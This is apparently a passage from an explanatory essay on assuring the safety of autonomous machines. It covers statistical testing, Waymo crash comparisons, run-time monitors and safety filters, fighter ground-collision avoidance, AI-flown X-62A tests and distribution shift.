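Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of its encounters with pedestrians. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below p needs enough encounters that a robot with rate p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

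e^(−pn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free encounters:

n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in a million encounters, the tester needs about three million encounters without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A robot that averages exactly one failure per million encounters would still pass by luck one time in twenty.

The 10,000 encounters without a failure in the earlier example show only that the robot fails less often than about once in 3,300 encounters. If it meets 500 people a day, it could still fail about once a week.

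*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10^−8 and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The human rate changes over time. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which lowers n to 250 million miles.

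These figures are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. At the 2013 rate, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage. The same test for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, would take 161 million miles.

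*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 engineering paper, criticises RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair for fleets that are far safer than human drivers and so have few deaths to count. But the 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the normal distribution, and a fleet driving 11 billion miles would have about 99 deaths on average, enough for the approximation to work.

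### What an update does to the evidence

The formula assumes that the same system drove every mile. If engineers change the braking software after 200 million miles, a different system drove those miles, so strictly the count starts again from zero. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week would have to leave its system unchanged for 69 weeks to reach 275 million.

When an update changes little, engineers can reasonably argue that miles driven with the previous version are still some evidence about the new one. This argument is easier to make for hand-written software, because engineers can often show which behaviour a change affects. Retraining a network may alter all its weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour stayed the same. Engineers can replay recorded situations through the new version, but that tests only those situations.

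In-service learning makes the problem worse because the system may differ slightly from one mile to the next. Testers also can't simply add up the miles of robots that learn separately.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Testers can also get more from a limited number of tests by choosing them carefully. One method, described in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026), is based on the idea that most faults arise from interactions among a few components. A tester can therefore cover every combination of two or three conditions rather than every combination of all of them.

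Suppose the delivery robot works by day or night, on dry or wet pavements, and with a full or empty hold. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Light | Pavement | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Empty |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Full |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Full |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Empty |

If the robot always skids on wet pavements at night, test 4 will reveal the fault, but if it skids only when the hold is also full, none of the four tests will.

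The share of combinations that needs testing falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but 121 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) describes an experiment on computer security settings, some of which stop a system from working properly. A program generated 20 configurations to cover 507 settings. If each setting is either on or off, there are more than 10^152 possible configurations.

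Testing every pair of conditions is often not enough. According to *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023), studies of real systems suggest that testing all pairs detects about half of software faults, while testing all combinations of six detects over 99%. For the ten conditions above, covering every combination of six would take at least a million tests. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for a learned detector, whose output may depend on thousands of pixels at once.

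*WM-Cov* (2026) applies the method to simulated driving. It scores a set of test drives on how many individual features they include and how many pairs of features, such as a type of interaction combined with a level of risk. A high score shows that the tests were varied but does not give a failure rate.

### Searching for failures

A search program concentrates on the situations most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a tester can vary how fast a simulated pedestrian walks and when she steps off the kerb. The program runs some random cases and records how close the robot comes to her in each. It keeps the cases where the robot came closest, changes them slightly and runs them again. After many rounds, it may find a case in which the robot hits her.

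*SimFusion* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Autoware, an open-source driving system, with scenarios that included another car cutting in and emergency braking. The method combines a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one, using a classifier trained on scenarios run in both. It found a confirmed failure every 44 seconds on average, or every 62 seconds counting the time spent collecting training data, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware. A rival method that uses a learned model to predict test results took 99 seconds. *SimFusion* also needed up to 31.4% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than a search that used only that simulator.

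Foresee, a tool described in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), starts from near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. It makes small changes to the situation just before each near miss, and many of the altered cases end in failure.

A search finds failures that engineers can fix, but it doesn't show how often each would happen. A hundred simulated collisions might correspond to one real collision a day or one a century. They may also all be variations of the same mistake. In the emergency-braking scenario, for example, *SimFusion* found a less varied set of failures than its rival.

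### Sampling rare events more often

A tester can estimate how often rare failures happen by deliberately oversampling dangerous situations and then correcting for it. This is called importance sampling. Each run has a weight:

weight = frequency of the situation in reality / frequency in the tests

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs.

Suppose someone steps out from behind a van in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the robot hits one in 100 of these people but nobody else. Its failure rate is one in a million, so a tester who matched real-life frequencies would need about 100 million runs to see 100 failures. If the tester instead makes someone step out in half of 20,000 runs, about 100 failures will still occur. The tester gives each failure a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing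 by 20,000 gives the same rate of one in a million, with one five-thousandth of the runs.

Real situations vary in many ways at once, so it is hard to know which situations to oversample. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) lists several methods that find them automatically. It notes that these methods assume simulation takes little compute, and that users generally choose which scenario features to vary without drawing directly on crash records.

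Setting the weights also requires knowing how common each situation is. If people actually step out from behind vans in one of every 1,000 encounters, the robot's true failure rate is ten times the estimate, even if every simulated run was perfectly realistic.

### The objection that nobody knows the distribution

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued that statistical sampling will not solve state-space explosion. To sample properly, testers need to know how often the system will encounter each situation, and for autonomous systems they probably won't know this, "even in the absence of an adversary". If a system learns after fielding, even predicting which states it could reach is difficult.

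This also applies to the simple formula for failure-free testing. Suppose the delivery robot fails once in 1,000 encounters with wheelchair users and never with anyone else. On streets where one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, it fails once in a million encounters. Outside a hospital where one pedestrian in 20 uses a wheelchair, it fails once in 20,000. Testers who measured the failure rate perfectly on the streets and assumed it was the same outside the hospital would underestimate the hospital rate by a factor of 50.

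Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a similar case in San Francisco. A driverless service was first tested in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service drove more in dense areas, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on its routes rose to over 30% above the average.

Testers can collect the sample where the machine will work. A taxi company can do this by expanding gradually, but an army can't rehearse a future war under real conditions. Testers can also report a separate failure rate for each condition. A hospital that knows a robot's failure rate with wheelchair users can work out its own risk, but this only helps with conditions that someone thought to list.

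Another response is to keep revising the estimate. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, a project for the Pentagon's operational testing office, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) developed Bayesian methods that combine contractors' tests, simulations and military trials, updating an estimate as new results arrive. They also recommended continuing to evaluate learning systems while they are in use. Continued evaluation should eventually correct a wrong assumption about the environment, but the first users bear the risk until it does.

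Sparrow and colleagues thought progress was possible. They wanted efficient searches for failures, instruments that record how a machine reached a decision, and an assurance argument that draws on all the evidence. They pointed out that the military already fields explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, which is too low to confirm by testing. But engineers understand the physics and chemistry of explosives far better than how a trained network will respond to something new.

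The objection is convincing against precise failure rates calculated before a machine enters service. It is much weaker against pair coverage and search, which testers use to find faults without estimating how common they are.

### How far simulation carries over

Testers need simulators because they can't stage thousands of near collisions with real people, but a simulator's errors limit what its results can prove. If one run in a million looks clean in the simulator but would have failed in reality, no number of clean runs can show that the true failure rate is well below one in a million. *SimFusion* requires a detailed simulator to confirm what a crude one finds, but the detailed simulator may also model the road inaccurately.

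People are especially hard to simulate. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) lists faithful simulation of environments that include humans as one of three main challenges for autonomous systems. For example, a simulator built from recordings of ordinary traffic would not include pedestrians who have learned that the robot always stops for them.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers now need to explore a machine's decisions as well as its physical limits. Aircraft simulators have good equations for lift, drag and loads, but they can still give an aircraft's camera network unrealistic pictures of clouds. Live trials have a similar weakness. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 workshop where military testers said that field conditions could be difficult to replicate.

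Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which are too rare to measure easily on the road. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a sample of human crashes doesn't include the kinds of crash that only software would cause.

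### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide better evidence because it comes from real traffic on the streets they serve. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the US road safety regulator and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It adjusts the human injury figures upwards because the police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used the same approach and covered 56.7 million miles.

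| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. That model gives a reduction of 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. These ranges account for chance, but they assume that the human benchmark rates are exact.

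Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

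That is almost the same as Waymo's own 82%, although the two benchmarks for human drivers differ widely. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 3.77. For San Francisco, the estimates are 1.27 and 6.71. The similar results suggest that the overall reduction is real, since each method treats Waymo and human drivers broadly alike. The results for individual cities are less certain.

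Some of the advantage comes from having fewer people to injure rather than from better driving, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. The results also don't cover snow or apply to other companies. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies by comparing the types of crash they have, but this can't show how often they crash.

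Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, which could hide a bad one. If one version drove 5 million miles with three times the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add about seven crashes and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Waymo assesses each version separately before release, so the safety of a new version depends more on that assessment than on the pooled record.

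Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge its rate of fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate rate for them. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove through the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a 33% chance of having none over that distance.

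At that human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 0.3% chance of having none, a 1.8% chance of at most one and a 6% chance of at most two. If Waymo's cars have been in no more than one, the evidence that they are safer than human drivers is already fairly strong, but two would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. Even a record with no fatal crashes would combine results from all the versions. To show with 95% confidence that the current version has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, Waymo would have to drive it about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

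## Limiting a learned controller while it runs

Neither proofs nor tests can fully establish that a complicated learned controller is safe, so the fourth goal in the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy was to manage without that guarantee. In this approach, called run-time assurance, engineers instead prove that a much simpler system can always keep the machine within limits.

The proof is easier because it involves far fewer variables. The delivery robot's detector may take in 10,000 pixels, but a mechanism that only has to stop the robot before it hits something may need two numbers, the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest object. The proof also doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds if engineers retrain the network or if the network keeps learning while in use.

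### Monitor, switch and backup

The strategy's glossary divides such a system into four parts:

1. **The untrusted component** is the learned controller. It runs the machine nearly all the time, although nobody has certified it to the level that the job requires.
2. **The monitor and switch** compares the machine's behaviour with fixed limits and disconnects the learned controller when necessary.
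3. **The transition component** takes the machine from wherever the learned controller left it to a condition that the backup can handle. In an aircraft, it might roll the wings level.
4. **The baseline component** is the backup, which performs a few critical functions using simple, deterministic rules.

Engineers have to certify everything except the first part.

The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. If the monitor waits until the machine crosses a limit, the backup may take over too late to recover. Under the glossary's definition, the monitor therefore takes into account "the time required to recover" as well as the limit itself. Engineers work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can still reach safety without crossing a limit. A robot one metre from a wall is in the set if it is moving slowly, but not if it is moving too fast to avoid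 the wall.

Engineers then prove that the backup keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any state in the set, and that the monitor always switches to the backup before the machine leaves the set.

### A braking example

Suppose a driverless van is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup simply brakes. It takes 0.5 seconds for the brakes to act after the monitor decides to intervene, and they then slow the van by 6 m/s every second. The distance needed is:

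distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The van covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay and 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres while braking, so the monitor must act while the obstacle is still at least 26.25 metres away. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the van can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so engineers would set the threshold at 27.75 metres.

At 10 m/s, the van needs only 13.3 metres to stop. The recoverable set is every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop.

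All of this depends on the estimate of friction. The table shows what happens if the monitor assumes 6 m/s² of braking and acts at 26.25 metres, but the road is too slippery to brake that hard.

| Braking the road allows | Distance needed | Speed when the van reaches the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 26.25 m | 0 |
| 5 m/s² | 30 m | 6.1 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 35.6 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 45 m | 10.6 m/s |

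Small errors in the monitor's estimate of braking matter a lot because a braking vehicle loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If the estimate is a fifth too high, the van hits the obstacle at about 40% of its original speed.

If engineers assumed 3 m/s² everywhere, the van would be safe on all four roads, but on a dry road the monitor would brake 18.75 metres earlier than necessary and would keep interrupting the learned controller in ordinary traffic. A monitor that estimates friction as it goes would interrupt less often, but the proof would depend on that estimate being right.

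### Changing the command as little as possible

A simple switch is also abrupt. The monitor does nothing at 27 metres and brakes as hard as it can a moment later. A safety filter is smoother. It checks every command from the learned controller and replaces any unsafe one with the closest safe command.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures how much margin is left. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at the edge. For the van, ignoring the delay to keep the arithmetic short, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

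h = d − v² / 12

The filter permits a command only if it satisfies this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which the command would change the margin, and γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as less of it remains. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 30 metres may shrink at up to 15 metres per second, and a margin of 10 metres at up to 5 metres per second. A margin of zero must not shrink, so h never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter selects the u that minimises (u − u_wanted)², where u_wanted is the learned controller's command.

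For the van, u is the acceleration. At 15 m/s, the distance shrinks by 15 metres per second, and accelerating at u makes the braking distance grow by 2.5u metres per second. The inequality becomes −15 − 2.5u ≥ −0.5h, or:

u ≤ 0.2h − 6

When the obstacle is 48.75 metres away, h is 30 and the van may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 33.75 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 18.75 metres it must brake at the full 6 m/s². If the learned controller is already braking as hard as required, the filter changes nothing.

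Aircraft rarely have such a neat formula for h. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate it by simulation instead. Their program repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, which in their tests was a level turn through 180 degrees. It takes the smallest margin at any point in the manoeuvre, and also checks that the aircraft ends up somewhere the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. It then mixes two commands:

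command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Here λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. At the edge of the set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far from the edge, λ is close to zero and the pilot barely notices the filter. The mixture isn't necessarily the safe command closest to the pilot's, but it takes less computation to find, which matters for a model with eight variables.

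In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested this on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. The filter supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to dive below 18,700 feet, and the filter prevented both. The researchers report success in all 14 tests, conducted over five flights.

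In the test that limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, however, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, but the aircraft lagged behind them and overshot. The proof applies only to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Engineers therefore have to set the filter's limits somewhat inside those the aircraft must not exceed.

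### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The system with the longest record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began using on F-16s in late 2014. It has the same structure, but it supervises a pilot instead of a learned controller. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or lose track of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

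According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude, and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands back control.

The Air Force gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it came last because fighters often fly low and fast deliberately, and a monitor that took the controls at the wrong moment could itself cause a crash.

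Testing ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 recoveries, provided the test dives resembled those pilots get into by accident.

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved vary by source and date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The most recent public count appears to be an Air Force figure from 2022 of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) repeats. The F-22 has one seat, so if these are the same 12 F-16s that Lockheed Martin counted, the system has saved 16 pilots.

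Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is a fairly safe judgment when the pilot is unconscious a few seconds from the ground. But the counts leave out any equipped aircraft that crashed into the ground anyway, so they don't give a success rate.

The US Marine Corps tested a similar system on its older F/A-18s between 2023 and 2025. According to The Aviationist, the Marines used 16 of the 64 test flights, over desert and mountains, to check that the system did not act when it shouldn't. These aircraft have only manual throttles, so the system can roll and pull up but can't add power. The Marines planned to field it in early 2026. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy is following with its newer F/A-18s.

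Ground-collision avoidance suits run-time assurance unusually well because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe.

### Watchdogs on test ranges

Test ranges had a more immediate need for monitors, because their staff often aborted a test when an unmanned vehicle left its planned path. D'Amico and Young (2018), in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, recall that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was often asked to "prove" that its autonomy software had no fatal flaw. These requests led them to rethink how to test such software.

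*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes the laboratory's answer, a system called TACE. An extra processor on the aircraft, the Watchdog, checks whether the aircraft has crossed a boundary, come too close to another vehicle or exceeded its own limits. If so, the Watchdog takes control of the autopilot from the autonomy software and carries out a response that the test director chose beforehand, such as pausing the test while the director decides whether to continue. A person can also fly the aircraft by remote control. The ground station adds simulated aircraft to what the autonomy software perceives, so testers can stage near collisions without risking a second aircraft.

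The Watchdog reacts after the aircraft has broken a rule, so a range has to set its boundaries with a safety margin. The Watchdog also relies on a wireless link from the ground for information about the surroundings, and that link can fail.

The Navy's Atlantic Test Range, the first range to adopt TACE, used only part of it. The range wanted to keep unmanned aircraft inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace without installing another processor on board, so the laboratory helped it build a ground display that warns the operator. The display is useful, but it leaves a person as the backup, which the 2015 strategy was meant to avoid.

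Civil aviation has a standard for the full architecture, F3269, which describes how to put a monitor and a trusted backup around a function too complex to certify by the usual methods. The standards organisation ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter

In early December 2022, researchers in a DARPA programme loaded AI software into the X-62A and let it fly the aircraft, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, in a Department of Defense video, called this the first time that machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path.

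The X-62A suits such experiments because outside software does not have to move the control surfaces itself. In the tests by Singletary and colleagues, the software commanded a roll rate or a load, and lower layers of the control system calculated how to produce it.

The DARPA programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of code. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones. Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* reports that the pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

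By the logic of failure-free testing, 21 flights provide very little evidence about the safety of any one agent, particularly when the software kept changing. The team could still fly, and engineers could change an agent overnight without first proving the new version safe, because safety depended on the pilots being able to take over.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes how engineers might combine a pilot with an automatic monitor in a flight test where a neural network flies one aircraft near another. The run-time assurance monitor prevents collisions while a safety pilot watches, and the boundaries leave the pilot enough space to recover if the monitor fails. Engineers also planned to test the monitor with a scripted controller that can head straight for a boundary every time, because a well-trained network might rarely go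 near one and so leave the monitor untested.

The early flights were easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A had not worked with real sensors or uncooperative opponents. That changed for sensors in April 2026, when AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* page counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. In parallel tests, the Test Pilot School put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft and tried improved safety rules that enforce limits set by users.

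### Combat aircraft without a pilot on board

The Air Force is now developing uncrewed fighters, which have no safety pilot to take over. One of them, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025. According to its manufacturer, it flew its first semi-autonomous mission in February 2026. Software from Collins Aerospace carried out the mission while the aircraft's own flight controls kept it flying (GA-ASI, 2026). D'Amico and Young predicted in 2018 that only the smallest class of drone would become fully autonomous in the near term, and the description "semi-autonomous" suggests that they were right about large ones.

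In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. The Air Force and the manufacturer traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. A run-time assurance system would rely on this kind of conventional component to take over from a learned controller and recover the aircraft. If the backup uses the wrong weight, its calculated recoverable set will be wrong too.

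### Where the method runs out

Run-time assurance needs a monitor with trustworthy sensing. Auto GCAS can use satellite positions and a map, but the delivery robot must detect pedestrians, who can't be mapped in advance. If its monitor needs a neural network to recognise a person, the part that engineers were supposed to verify contains an unverified component. They could instead use a laser rangefinder that detects anything solid, but the robot would then also stop for drifting plastic bags.

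The monitor is also less reliable as a safeguard if it shares sensors with the learned controller. Suppose the controller heads into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one danger in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the robot has an accident once in 10 million hours. But if both rely on the same camera and low sun blinds it, they fail together, and the accident rate could be thousands of times higher.

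The backup also needs a safe state to reach. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a complete backup for an aircraft has to be able to land it. Garmin's Autoland can do this. More than 2,500 civil aircraft had it by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency. Even landing may not be safe for a fighter over hostile territory.

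Sometimes no backup exists. Suppose the van is doing 15 m/s in dense traffic, with a lorry 10 metres behind at the same speed. The lorry's driver takes one second to react to the van's brakes, and the lorry then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the van brakes as hard as it can, it stops in 18.75 metres and the lorry runs into it. To avoid this, the van has to brake over at least 27.5 metres, and its own half-second delay brings the total to 35 metres. If someone steps out 30 metres ahead, the van can't brake in a way that avoids both the person and the lorry.

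A monitor could have prevented this only by acting earlier, for example by slowing the van until the lorry overtook or fell back. In heavy traffic, another vehicle would soon fill the gap. The van can still choose the less harmful collision, but that takes the kind of judgment engineers had left to the learned controller because they couldn't write it as a simple rule.

A monitor also enforces only the limits that someone has specified. A filter that keeps a fighter between two altitudes will not stop it from attacking the wrong target within that range.

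All these difficulties are worse for a software agent acting on the internet. Engineers have no equations that predict how a website or a person will respond to it, as they do for a braking van. A backup cannot undo many of its actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password. Even stopping may not be safe if the agent is halfway through moving a company's records. Developers instead restrict which files, accounts and tools an agent can use, use other software to check its actions, and require a person's approval for some of the riskier actions.

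## Unpredictable environments

Engineers can set limits and build backups only for dangers they have thought of. Yet the Department of Defense wrote in the 2015 strategy that "the power of autonomous agents" lies in coping with untested conditions. Testers have evidence about the conditions they have tried, but a simpler automated machine might have coped with those too. Autonomy is most useful in conditions they haven't tried, where they have no direct evidence that the machine will behave correctly.

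The working group wanted templates for requirements that state how a vehicle must perform in "unknown and untested" conditions. Such a requirement is easy to write, for example that a delivery robot must never hit anyone, whatever the weather. But testing alone can't verify it, because it also applies to conditions that nobody has tested.

Factories avoid the dilemma by controlling the robot's surroundings. Leahy and colleagues class an assembly robot as automated, however intelligent it is, because engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. The makers of a delivery robot can't control the pavement this way.

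### Environments that react

People's reactions to a machine, which the working group called a "cognitive feedback loop", can quickly make its predictions wrong. Suppose that during the delivery robot's tests, 5% of people waiting at a kerb step out in front of it. A program that always predicts "will wait" is right 95% of the time. A few months later, the robot and the street are the same, but local people have learned that the robot always stops, and 40% of those waiting step out. The program's accuracy falls to 60%.

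Retraining on the new data may not solve the problem. The robot would slow down for everyone at the kerb, which would make stepping out even safer, so more people would do it and the new data would soon be out of date. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that people respond weakly enough to each change in the model. If they respond strongly, it may never converge.

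### Distribution shift

Amodei and colleagues included distribution shift in their 2016 list of AI safety problems. It means that p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x with correct answer y in the training data, differs from q(x, y), the same probability in use. If the test data also come from p, the test results may not show how well the system will perform in use.

If the conditions fall into groups, such as kinds of weather, then:

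accuracy in use = sum over all conditions of (share of cases in use × accuracy in that condition)

Suppose the robot's detector is 99.8% accurate in dry weather and 60% accurate in heavy rain, and 2% of the test pictures show heavy rain.

| | Share in dry weather | Share in heavy rain | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 98% | 2% | 99.0% |
| A stormy week | 30% | 70% | 71.9% |

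The detector has not changed, but its error rate has risen from 1% to 28%. Testers who recorded the weather could have predicted this from their results, but they would have no error rate for snow if none of the test pictures showed it.

In this example, only the mix of inputs changed, and a picture of a person still meant a person. When pedestrians learned to step out, the correct answer for the same input changed. A picture of someone at the kerb had meant that the person would wait, but now it meant that they would cross. Training the predictor on more pictures from the old tests would make it worse, because it would learn the old answer.

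### Restricting where the machine works

The oldest answer is to keep q close to p by using the machine only where its makers have tested it. Carmakers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It can specify road types, map areas, times of day, weather and traffic. A driverless taxi might be allowed on city streets in light rain but not on mountain roads in snow.

Leahy and colleagues think the idea would be useful for other machines, but note that roads are relatively structured and that homes vary in different ways. The machine or its operator also has to be able to check whether the domain's conditions hold, which is easy for "no snow" but not for "no unusual behaviour by pedestrians".

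A domain describes where the machine should be safe, but engineers still have to find the dangers inside it. Carmakers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built. For example, low sun can dazzle a working camera, and the car may then miss a cyclist. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

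Statisticians can roughly estimate how much is left to find. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind:

chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total encounters

If testers log 100,000 encounters and 40 kinds of situation appear only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 1 in 2,500. A robot that meets 500 people a day would meet a new kind of situation roughly every five days. The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort situations into kinds, and it assumes that future encounters come from the same streets as past ones. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations will be.

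### Varied training in simulation

Engineers can train a system on a wider range of conditions instead of restricting where it is used. They vary a simulator's settings at random, so that real-world conditions are more likely to fall within the range covered in training.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a small four-legged robot, training its controller entirely in simulation while varying friction, load, motor strength and the shape of the ground. One network learned to walk using a summary of the true simulated conditions. A real robot has no such summary, so a second network learned to estimate it from about the last half-second of movement. If a foot sinks into sand, the robot's joints move differently from what the controller commanded, and the estimate changes within a fraction of a second.

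The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70% on steps down a hiking trail. The simulator had contained no stairs or sinking ground, so random variation can prepare a machine for some things that nobody simulated, probably because sand affects the legs much as other combinations of friction and terrain do. This doesn't extend to events of a different type, such as a police officer raising a hand, because practice on slippery ground doesn't teach a robot what the gesture means.

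Problems can also go unnoticed in simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, which engineers tested in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

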